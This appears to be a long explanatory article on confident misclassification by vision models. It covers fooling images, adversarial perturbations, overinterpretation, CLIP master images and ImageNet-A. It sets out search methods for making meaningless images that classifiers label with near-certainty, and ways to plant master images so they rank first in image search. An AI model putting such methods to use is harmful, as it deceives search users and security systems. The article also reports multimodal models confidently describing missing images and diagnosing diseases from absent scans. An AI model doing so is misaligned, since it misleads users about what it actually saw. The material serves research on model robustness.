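# Confident misclassification by vision models of images humans find easy

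## What does it mean for a vision model to be confidently wrong?

An image classifier takes a picture, as a grid of pixel values, and returns a label such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths until the network's outputs match the labels on many example pictures. The classifier also gives its label a probability between 0 and 1, which researchers call its confidence. A classifier is confidently wrong when it gives an incorrect label with high confidence.

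A confident error is puzzling when a person can see at a glance what an image shows, or that it shows no object at all, but a network labels it as an unrelated object with at least 99% confidence. Mixing up breeds of terrier is unsurprising, because people do it too.

Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 14,197,122 images sorted under 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research uses the subset used for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 categories, photographs from Flickr and search engines, and exactly one official label per photograph. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012 with a top-5 error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*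 (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023). A top-5 error means that the official label is not among the network's five best guesses.

In 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94%, lower than the 5.1% of a human annotator who had practised on the dataset. The comparison slightly overstates the network's ability, because the human mistakes came mainly from fine distinctions (the list of categories includes 120 kinds of dog) and from not realising that a category was on the list. The paper included a caution that its result did not show machines to be better at recognising objects in general.

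The official labels are also less reliable than they seem. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a re-annotation of 20,000 ImageNet test photographs in which roughly 20% had more than one valid label. If a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it is labelled "monitor", a network that predicts "desk" is marked wrong, though no person would call that a mistake. A mismatch with the official label should therefore count as an error only if a person looking at the picture agrees that the answer is wrong.

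### How a model arrives at a label

AlexNet is a convolutional network (CNN). It slides small filters, each a few pixels across, over the whole picture. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a patch of colour, wherever it appears. Each later layer applies filters to the map of responses from the layer before, and so responds to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer turns the final responses into one raw score per label. Many of the older experiments use a CNN named ResNet-50.

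A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. At every layer, it updates each patch's numbers using those of all the others. Patches in opposite corners can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers to connect them. Like a CNN, a ViT outputs one raw score per label. Wichmann and Geirhos date the switch from CNNs to ViTs to about 2020.

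Contrastive vision-language models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, have no built-in list of labels. They have one network for images and another for text. Training on captioned images leads the networks to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, the user writes candidate captions ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a truck") and the model picks the closest. Each caption's similarity to the picture serves as its raw score.

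A multimodal model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini converts the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the user's question to write an answer one piece of a word at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, but it has no single probability for "cat" among 1,000 alternatives. A researcher who wants its confidence must either calculate it from the word probabilities, if the company makes them available, or ask the model how sure it is. Neither measure is the same quantity as an ordinary classifier's confidence, and the two may disagree.

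### Logits and softmax

The raw scores go by the name of logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For $K$ labels with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the labels. For example, suppose a classifier with three labels, cat, dog and truck, gives a picture logits of 9, 4 and 2. The exponentials are about 8,103, 54.6 and 7.4, which add up to 8,165. Dividing each by the sum gives 99.2% for cat, 0.7% for dog and 0.1% for truck, so the confidence is 99.2%.

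A lead of 5 points was enough for near-certainty because the exponential turns it into a probability ratio of about 148 to 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many high-confidence mistakes to this fast growth, since a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a great deal. With more labels, the top label needs a larger lead. If there are 1,000 labels and the other 999 are tied, a lead of 5 gives the top label a probability of only 13%, and it needs a lead of about 11.5 to reach 99%.

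Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each score in the example gives logits of −1, −6 and −8, but cat still gets 99.2%. The first set of scores could come from a picture with strong evidence for a cat, and the second from a picture with hardly any evidence for anything on the list. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, which might have hinted that no label fits.

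### Why an ordinary classifier can't answer "none of these"

A network's probabilities must sum to one across its available labels, so some label always ranks highest. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) calls such a network "closed set" and includes the example of a photograph of rocks that a network trained on ImageNet labels as a baseball. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) attributes the high scores to the same cause: softmax measures how likely a known class is relative to the other known classes, so an unfamiliar object can score very high if it is much nearer to one known class than to the rest.

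A well-trained classifier's softmax output approaches the true probability of each class given the picture, but *Recognition Awareness* (2021) argues that this holds only if the picture belongs to one of the known classes. On that view, if the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a score of 99.2% for "cat" means that a picture showing one of the three is almost certainly of a cat. The user can't tell from the output whether the picture shows any of them.

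Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. A photograph of an animal missing from the label list is OOD, and so is television static. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to read handwritten digits, then fed it random noise. The network's average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%.

Adding an "other" category would give a classifier an answer for unfamiliar objects, but Bendale and Boult point out that no training set can contain examples of everything a camera might record. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold helped somewhat in their experiments, but it can't catch a wrong answer given with high confidence. Contrastive models have much the same problem, because a caption such as "a photo of something else" is just one more candidate in the comparison. A multimodal model can write that it sees no object, if its training has made that answer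 likely enough. Calibration is a separate property that describes whether a given confidence level matches the share of answers at that level that are right.

### What "easy for humans" means

The simplest way to measure how easy a picture is for people is to let them look at it as long as they like and count how many get it right. A related measure is agreement among viewers, which doesn't require knowing the right answer beforehand. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people separately judged whether each proposed label applied to a photograph, answering yes or no if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. If all five give the same yes or no answer, that is good evidence that the picture is clear.

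Neither measure separates a picture that people grasp instantly from one they work out after a few seconds. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, therefore measured the shortest viewing time that people need. A photograph appeared on a screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image, called a mask, followed at once to cut short visual processing, and the viewer then chose one of 50 object names. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration. The minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of them chose correctly. The team collected 200,382 judgments on 4,771 photographs, about half from ImageNet and the rest from ObjectNet, a set of pictures that people took of objects in their homes.

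In the laboratory, people given 10 seconds were right nearly 100% of the time, so almost every photograph was easy by the untimed measure. Brief flashes revealed differences in difficulty, and the photographs people needed longer to recognize tended to show odd lighting or partly hidden objects. Mayo and colleagues also found that close to 90% of performance on these two test sets comes from photographs that are easy for people even by the stricter measure, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model handles harder pictures. Their setup made the task easier for people in some ways, because they cropped each photograph around its object, used only household items, and supplied the list of names.

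Whether people or a model perform better can depend on how long people see each image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, to approximate the single forward pass in which a CNN processes an image. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed viewers objects for 40 or 150 milliseconds, and later showed them the same images with no time limit, where they took 2.0 seconds on average to respond. Brief viewing is the fairer test of whether two visual systems work alike, but untimed viewing is usually more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier, because a person checking its output can look again.

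For meaningless patterns, "easy" means that people report no object when they are free to say so. A viewer who must pick one of 50 names can't answer "nothing", and neither can a closed-set network, so people shown these images need a question that allows that answer.

### The evidence, and a neighbouring problem

The oldest of the three bodies of evidence concerns fooling images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a computer search to produce patterns that people could not recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects, often with 99.99% confidence.

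In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs that people can identify but classifiers reliably get wrong, including a test set named ImageNet-A. Geirhos and colleagues studied which features of a picture networks rely on. When they gave the outline of a cat the skin of an elephant, people still saw a cat, while CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly classified the image by the skin.

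All of this is easy to confuse with a better-known failure, the adversarial perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from images that a network classified correctly and computed tiny changes, close to invisible to a person, that made it answer something else. In symbols, take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ that it labels correctly. A change $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation if

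$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$$

where $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. In the targeted version the attacker also picks the wrong label in advance. Wichmann and Geirhos turned a photograph of bananas into a "crocodile" for ResNet-50 without altering any pixel value by more than 1% of its range. The wrong answers often come with high confidence too, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported.

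A perturbed banana still looks like a banana, and the model misclassifies it because someone computed a change to cause that error. A fooling image also comes from a search, but there is no original image it must resemble, and a person sees nothing recognizable in it. A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph. Wichmann and Geirhos object to the name for this reason, and argue that these photographs are simply hard images that have nothing to do with adversarial examples. Their objection to the word "adversarial" is fair, but "hard" also needs qualifying, because the pictures are hard for classifiers and people can mostly still name what is in them.

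### Two readings

These results may mean that networks recognise objects differently from people and will therefore keep making some kinds of mistakes that people don't, however high their average scores become. Alternatively, the mistakes may be limited to particular models, mostly CNNs from the 2010s that learned 1,000 labels from about a million photographs, and may fade with broader training data and better designs.

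Wichmann and Geirhos reviewed evidence for both readings. In a 2021 comparison of 52 networks, those trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy on distorted and otherwise unusual pictures, which favours the second reading. But even the best of the 52 agreed with people about which images were difficult only about half as well as people agreed with one another, which favours the first. Accuracy alone can't settle the question, because a newer model could make far fewer mistakes and still make them on pictures that no person would get wrong. If the second reading is right, newer models should make fewer of these errors on new pictures chosen without regard to older networks' failures, and the remaining errors should increasingly be on images that people also find difficult.

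## How can a network be almost certain that a meaningless pattern is a familiar object?

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their computer search would produce recognisable pictures, but it mostly produced abstract patterns and static. If a high score for "starfish" required an image that looks like a starfish, the search should have produced pictures of starfish.

The experiments used two CNNs, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet reads handwritten digits and was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale pictures of the digits 0 to 9. It got 0.94% of the test digits wrong. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and its top-ranked label was wrong for 42.6% of the test photographs.

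The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters candidates at random and keeps the ones that score better. This version, called MAP-Elites, stores the best image found so far for every label. At each step it picks a stored image, alters it and passes the result to the network. If the network gives the altered image a higher confidence for any label than it gave that label's stored image, the altered image replaces the stored one. The search needs the network's output probabilities but no knowledge of its internal connections.

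The results depended on how the search represented an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise and changed independently, so the images still looked much like television static. In the indirect encoding, the search altered a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. A CPPN combines simple functions such as sines and bell curves, so a single change can affect the whole picture. A sine of the vertical position gives repeating stripes, and a bell curve of the horizontal position gives left-right symmetry. CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder, people chose which images to breed from, and AlexNet often gave the resulting pictures much the same labels as their makers did.

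With LeNet, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though the images looked nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, which was harder, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 labels after 20,000 generations, although it reached at least 99% for 45 of them. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, and many of its images scored 99.99% or more. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a similar median, 86.7%, for AlexNet on real test photographs that it labelled correctly.

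Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which uses the network's internal connections. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's confidence in a chosen label, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. This produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. When they also shrank the pixel values towards the average at every step, the images became more recognisable and the confidence fell slightly.

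A person who knows the label a network gave to a CPPN pattern can often find a detail that fits it. For example, the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one element many times, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects, since a network that had learned the structure of a fox should give a lower score to a picture with many pairs of fox ears.

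Cats and dogs were the hardest labels to produce with high confidence. ImageNet has many breeds, so a pattern that raises the score of one spaniel breed probably raises the score of another too, and softmax then splits the probability between them. The network may also have been harder to fool about cats and dogs because it was trained on more photographs of them than of most things.

### Transfer and retraining

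Fooling images exploit some features that different networks learn in common and others peculiar to the network under attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether images evolved to fool one network also fooled another. They first compared pairs of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same label to 64.4% of the CPPN images on average, but both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1%. In tests of two CNNs with different designs, AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 labels, chance agreement would be about 0.1%.

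Averaging the confidence of three different CNNs gave only partial protection. A search for images that raised this average still found some with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

Adding fooling images to LeNet's training data under their own label did not stop new ones from fooling it. The researchers added 6,000 CPPN images as an eleventh class, retrained the network, evolved new fooling images against it, added some of those, and repeated the process. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the fifteenth network's training set, but new images evolved against it still had a median confidence of 99.15%.

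On ImageNet, the same repair worked much better. After AlexNet was trained with 9,000 CPPN images as a 1,001st class, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new class needed about seven times as many images as an ordinary class. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are simple arrangements of strokes.

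However, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class. It had learned to detect a style of drawing, whether or not the drawing showed an object, so images made in some other way could still fool it.

### Where the confidence comes from

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these networks are discriminative classifiers, which learn the probability of each label given a picture, $p(y \mid x)$. Learning this only requires finding boundaries between the classes, not learning what members of a class look like.

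Suppose a network is trained to classify images as cats, dogs or trucks. Training divides the space of all possible images into three regions, one for each class. The cat region contains all the cat photographs, but they fill a tiny part of it, and the rest consists of images unlike any photograph. Ordinary training never penalises high confidence on those images because it includes no examples of them. An image deep inside the region, far from any boundary, can therefore get a higher confidence than a photograph of a real cat. Similarly, in a network with 1,000 classes, an image can score highly as a baseball if it has only the features that separate baseballs from the other classes, such as red stitching. It need not be round if many other classes are round too.

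A generative model would also learn $p(x)$, the probability of the picture, and could lower its confidence in its answer when that probability is low. In 2015 such models didn't work well enough on ImageNet to test the idea. Later researchers found that generative models can assign high probability to pictures unlike their training data, which makes the idea less promising.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a result about how networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, treat inputs far from the training data. ReLU is the function $\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It was standard in the CNNs of the 2010s.

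The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear. The space of inputs splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Now take any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it, and since there are finitely many of them, the line must eventually stay in one region for good. From then on, the lead of the top label $k$ over any other label $j$ is

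$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

The first term grows without limit while the second stays fixed. Softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a probability ever closer to one, so

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

This holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have identical weights in the final region. A normally trained network should meet this condition very easily.

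In the example with logits of 9, 4 and 2 for cat, dog and truck, doubling the input doubles the logits to 18, 8 and 4, if we ignore the constants. Cat's lead over dog grows from 5 to 10, and the confidence in cat rises from 99.2% to above 99.99%, even though the doubled input contains no more evidence of a cat.

Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples, instead give nearly equal probabilities to all labels when the input is far from every example.

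The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much it matters. They multiplied random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit reader and 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After the cut, confidence still exceeded 95% for 98.7% of the images in the digit test and 99.9% in the CIFAR-10 test. So for these small networks, scaling up an input as the theorem describes also produces confident errors on valid images.

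They also tried to fix the problem by adding noise images to the training, searching near each one for the variation with the highest confidence, and pushing the network towards equal probabilities for all labels. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on such worst-case noise fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the 10% minimum for ten labels, and accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't fall. But confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with other classes, stayed at 76.4%. As with the CPPN patterns, the network learned about the kind of strange image it had trained on, not about strange images in general.

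Changes to the architecture can prevent the unlimited growth. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially designed extra class is enough. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard range, keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, so Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to them. But a bounded logit can still exceed the others by enough to make the network almost certain.

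### Confidence from a small fraction of the pixels

Fooling images are synthetic, so they don't show whether networks also rely on meaningless patterns in real photographs. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) tested this by deleting pixels. For CIFAR-10, the procedure repeatedly blanked out the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its label, until only 5% of the pixels remained, in their original colours.

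A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, labelled 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. Its average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. Its accuracy on a random 5% of the pixels was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people shown a sample of the remnants got 19.2% right, whereas human accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images is about 94%.

On ImageNet, the CNN Inception v3 needed an average of only 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Those pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were sky.

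Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning high confidence based on parts of an image in which people find nothing meaningful. It differs from a confident error because the label is usually correct. The result proves that the network can assign the label without the whole panda, but not that it ignores the panda when all of it is visible, because the remnants are unlike the training photographs, none of which is 95% blank.

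To test whether the original networks were simply overconfident and the remnants contained nothing useful, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on remnants alone. The new networks reached about 95% accuracy on the remnants of test images, which suggests that the sparse pixels contain real statistical patterns that carry over to new pictures.

This check has a weakness, though, because a trained network chose which pixels to keep. Their arrangement may encode that network's answer, and a new network could learn to read the code. Other networks trained on full images correctly classified only 26% to 29% of one ResNet-18's remnants, as we would expect if much of the signal were specific to the network that chose the pixels. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what is enough for a particular network to classify an image than about what the photographs contain.

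Overinterpretation seems related to ordinary mistakes. The smallest sufficient set of pixels was consistently smaller for photographs that a network misclassified than for those it got right, even though the network was less confident in its mistakes. Averaging several networks or randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and use increased the number of pixels needed. Random deletion also raised ResNet-18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from about 75% to 80%.

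### Fooling images in newer classifiers

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the 2015 searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also introduced a much simpler search that starts with a black image. At each of 50,000 steps, the search changes one colour value of one random pixel and keeps the change if confidence in the target label rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

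| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2015 settings | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, longer search | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, 2015 settings | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, longer search | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| One pixel at a time | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The direct encoding did poorly on AlexNet in 2015 mostly because the search wasn't run for long enough. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool in most of the tests, but the transformer, the newest of the three, was the easiest to fool with unstructured noise. The one-pixel search altered less than 4% of the image, so its results are almost entirely black with scattered coloured dots. ResNet-50's mean confidence under that search was 79.5%, so the search failed for a fair number of labels, which the medians don't show.

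Retraining helped less than it had in 2015. AlexNet's median confidence on CPPN images fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, and the one-pixel search, with three times as many attempts, got above 97% on all three retrained networks. ResNet-50 under the direct encoding was an exception, falling from 79.5% to 2.6%. The most likely reason retraining helped less is that Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network.

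Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably state of the art, which is generous for a design from 2020. All three networks were also trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The experiment is strong evidence that switching from a CNN to a transformer doesn't remove fooling images, but it doesn't show whether far more varied training data would.

Another possible remedy is adversarial training, which adds perturbed images with their correct labels to the training set. This makes networks more resistant to small perturbations. Carter and colleagues still found overinterpretation in an adversarially trained network, although some researchers have suggested that such training leads networks to use more meaningful features.

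Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered photographs as heavily as possible while keeping the network's original label. A ResNet-18 stayed about 100% confident as CIFAR-10 images turned into coloured noise, and adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success here either. The evidence that people can't recognise these images is thin, since it comes mainly from a second network, which still labelled 48.5% of the heavily altered ones correctly, and from a pilot with five people.

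The search gave more encouraging results when Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) changed how it builds images. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, they represented an image as a sum of layers, from very coarse to very fine, and adjusted all the layers together by gradient ascent. When they applied this method to ordinary pre-trained classifiers and to CLIP, it produced pictures in which people could recognise the requested object.

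These models have learned a good deal about what objects look like, which weakens the claim that networks learn only the boundaries between classes. Whether a search for high-scoring images ends in a picture or in noise depends partly on which images it can easily reach, and when pixels can change independently, fine-grained noise is the easiest to reach. The same network can still give high scores to both recognizable pictures and meaningless images.

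### One image for many captions

Contrastive models such as CLIP have a version of the problem that ordinary classifiers lack. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and scores the match by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The maximum score is 1, but even a well-matched pair typically scores only about 0.3. This is because CLIP's training leaves images and texts in separate parts of the vector space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

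Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reasoned that an image unlike any photograph might land in the gap and so lie closer to many captions than the right photographs do. They searched for an image $x$ that made the lowest of its similarities $s$ to a set of captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ as high as possible:

$$\max_x \; \min_k \; s(x, c_k)$$

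One such image, meaningless to people, scored about 0.54 for the title of each of ten famous paintings, while the real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. Another image, made for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real test photographs in those classes and 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same general kind, were vulnerable too.

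These high similarities do not imply high confidence in the sense of a softmax probability. If an image matches ten captions equally well, a classifier choosing among those ten would give each a probability of about 10%. The danger is in image search, which ranks many images against one caption. A single planted picture could rank first for both "Mona Lisa" and "The Starry Night".

Moving the numbers that represent images and text closer together made the existing master images almost useless, cutting that 99.92% to 3.2%. But when Freiberger and colleagues searched for new master images after this change, the best one still outscored 63.2% of the real photographs.

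### Blank and missing images in multimodal models

Few tests have directly tried fooling images on current multimodal models. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the model received a question that presupposed a relevant picture, but the picture was empty, irrelevant or missing.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested still described visual details, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the missing image was supposed to be a medical scan, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a disease more often than it reported a normal result.

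In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions paired with the right picture, a wrong picture or a plain black one, and prompted them to answer directly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty for about 76% of the wrong and black pictures, and GPT-5.4 for about 97%. These figures combine the two kinds of picture, so they don't show how the models responded to black pictures alone.

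When the prompt required the models to first classify the picture as relevant, unrelated or blank, failure rates fell to about 15% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 24% for GPT-5.4, but several weaker models barely improved. Much of the stronger models' failure therefore comes from accepting the question's premise, not from an inability to distinguish a black rectangle from an X-ray.

A multimodal model that describes a missing scan is filling in what the text suggests, which is a different fault from AlexNet's, because AlexNet had no text to go on when it labelled a pattern of pixels "starfish". To test whether AlexNet's fault persists, researchers would need to run a search like the 2015 one against a current multimodal model, ask it an open question such as "What, if anything, does this show?", and ask people the same question about the same images.

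### Does it matter if nobody meets such images?

One objection to the more alarmed readings of the 2015 paper is largely right. CPPN patterns don't turn up in ordinary photographs, and finding a fooling image requires either access to the network's internal connections or thousands of queries that return a confidence score. Fooling images also don't show how often a classifier makes mistakes in ordinary use.

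Some people may have a reason to make meaningless patterns that a network confidently misclassifies. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such patterns could be used to fool a security camera, or hidden in the background of a web page to mislead an image-based search engine. Freiberger and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a master image (one that a model matches to many different text prompts) online and wait for a search engine to collect it, without anyone looking at it.

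An attacker needs access to the target model or a close copy, because many fooling images don't work on other networks. In Borji's tests on ImageNet photographs, a second network kept the original label for only about 10% of the altered images, and for none of the most heavily altered ones.

Some meaningless inputs arise without an attacker or a search for images that fool the model. Asadi and colleagues warn that when an upload fails or a user forgets to attach a file, a model may describe a picture it never received. This is probably the most common way people run into the problem today.

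Another problem with the objection is that fooling images show that a classifier can be 99% confident without having found anything that looks like the object, contrary to what many people would assume. A nearly black image labeled "fountain" is one example. The same can happen with real photographs. If sky alone is enough for Inception v3 to report a traffic light, an ordinary photograph with a similar sky and no traffic light might get the same label.

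## Why do some ordinary photographs defeat classifiers, and do they still?

Hendrycks and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-A from 7,500 unaltered photographs, selected because classifiers get them wrong. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, a typical classifier is right at least 90% of the time. On ImageNet-A, a CNN called DenseNet-121 was right 2.16% of the time, while random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

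By April 2025 the best score was 92.6%. Because of how the researchers chose the pictures, neither score shows how often a classifier would be wrong about someone's own photographs.

### How the photographs were chosen

Adversarial filtering builds a test set by keeping only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ResNet-50 because it was widely used.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" first narrowed ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200, chosen so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. It left out classes that overlap, classes that often serve as backdrops (such as "valley") and things that had changed a lot since 2012 (such as the iPod).

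They then downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with these classes, and added more from the search engine DuckDuckGo. Two ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each photograph. One had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet network limited to those 200 answers. The researchers threw out a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

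Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were common, so the researchers shortlisted at most 15 images of each. Graduate students who had memorised the classes made the final selection, keeping clear photographs that showed only one class.

For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter removed about 89% of them as too easy, leaving 8,925. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students picked 80, about one in a thousand of the photographs downloaded. They could have picked hundreds more, but ImageNet-A is still a collection of rare failures.

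An ImageNet-A error isn't necessarily a confident error, because the filter's confidence rule applies only to the correct class. A photograph can pass the filter when the network is nearly certain of a wrong answer or when it spreads its probability over dozens of wrong answers. A companion set, ImageNet-O, does select for high confidence, but its objects belong to none of the known classes.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples from ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. The model labelled a stingray a volcano with 87.8% confidence and gave "stingray" 3%. It labelled a lynx a park bench with 72.8% confidence and gave "lynx" 0.07%. It also labelled a garter snake a stone wall, but with only 32.2% confidence, low enough that a sensible user would treat the label as a guess.

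Pictures that fool ResNet-50 were also hard for other networks. AlexNet scored 1.77% on them, and a newly trained ResNet-50 that had no part in the filtering scored 2.17%. CNNs trained on ImageNet evidently share most of these weaknesses.

### What throws the networks off

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several kinds of mistake. In one kind, the network overgeneralizes a visual pattern, labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) or a digital clock as a calculator. In another, it infers an object from its usual surroundings, such as a shovel from snow, a hummingbird from a hummingbird feeder, or a capuchin monkey from leafy branches. Networks also relied heavily on colour and texture. One network confidently labelled a photograph as a banana, but labelled it correctly after the researchers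 changed its colours.

The answers could be erratic, too. Different pictures of a swimming alligator got the labels "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Apart from the colour change, these are impressions from looking at pictures. Li and colleagues tested the part about backgrounds on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs, using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions that contributed most to a label. In about 70% of the photographs that ResNeXt-50 got wrong, the highlighted regions did not overlap the object at all.

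Li and colleagues then had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in every photograph, and gave the networks only what was inside the box. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the network rescales every input to the same size. When the researchers kept the objects at roughly their original size, accuracy reached 16.94%. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the gain came from removing the background and a third from enlarging the object.

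The filter picked photographs that ResNet-50 failed on in their original form, so almost any change to them might help it, but this effect is small. The newly trained ResNet-50, which has the same design and was trained on the same pictures, gives a rough measure of the effect, and it recovered only about 2%.

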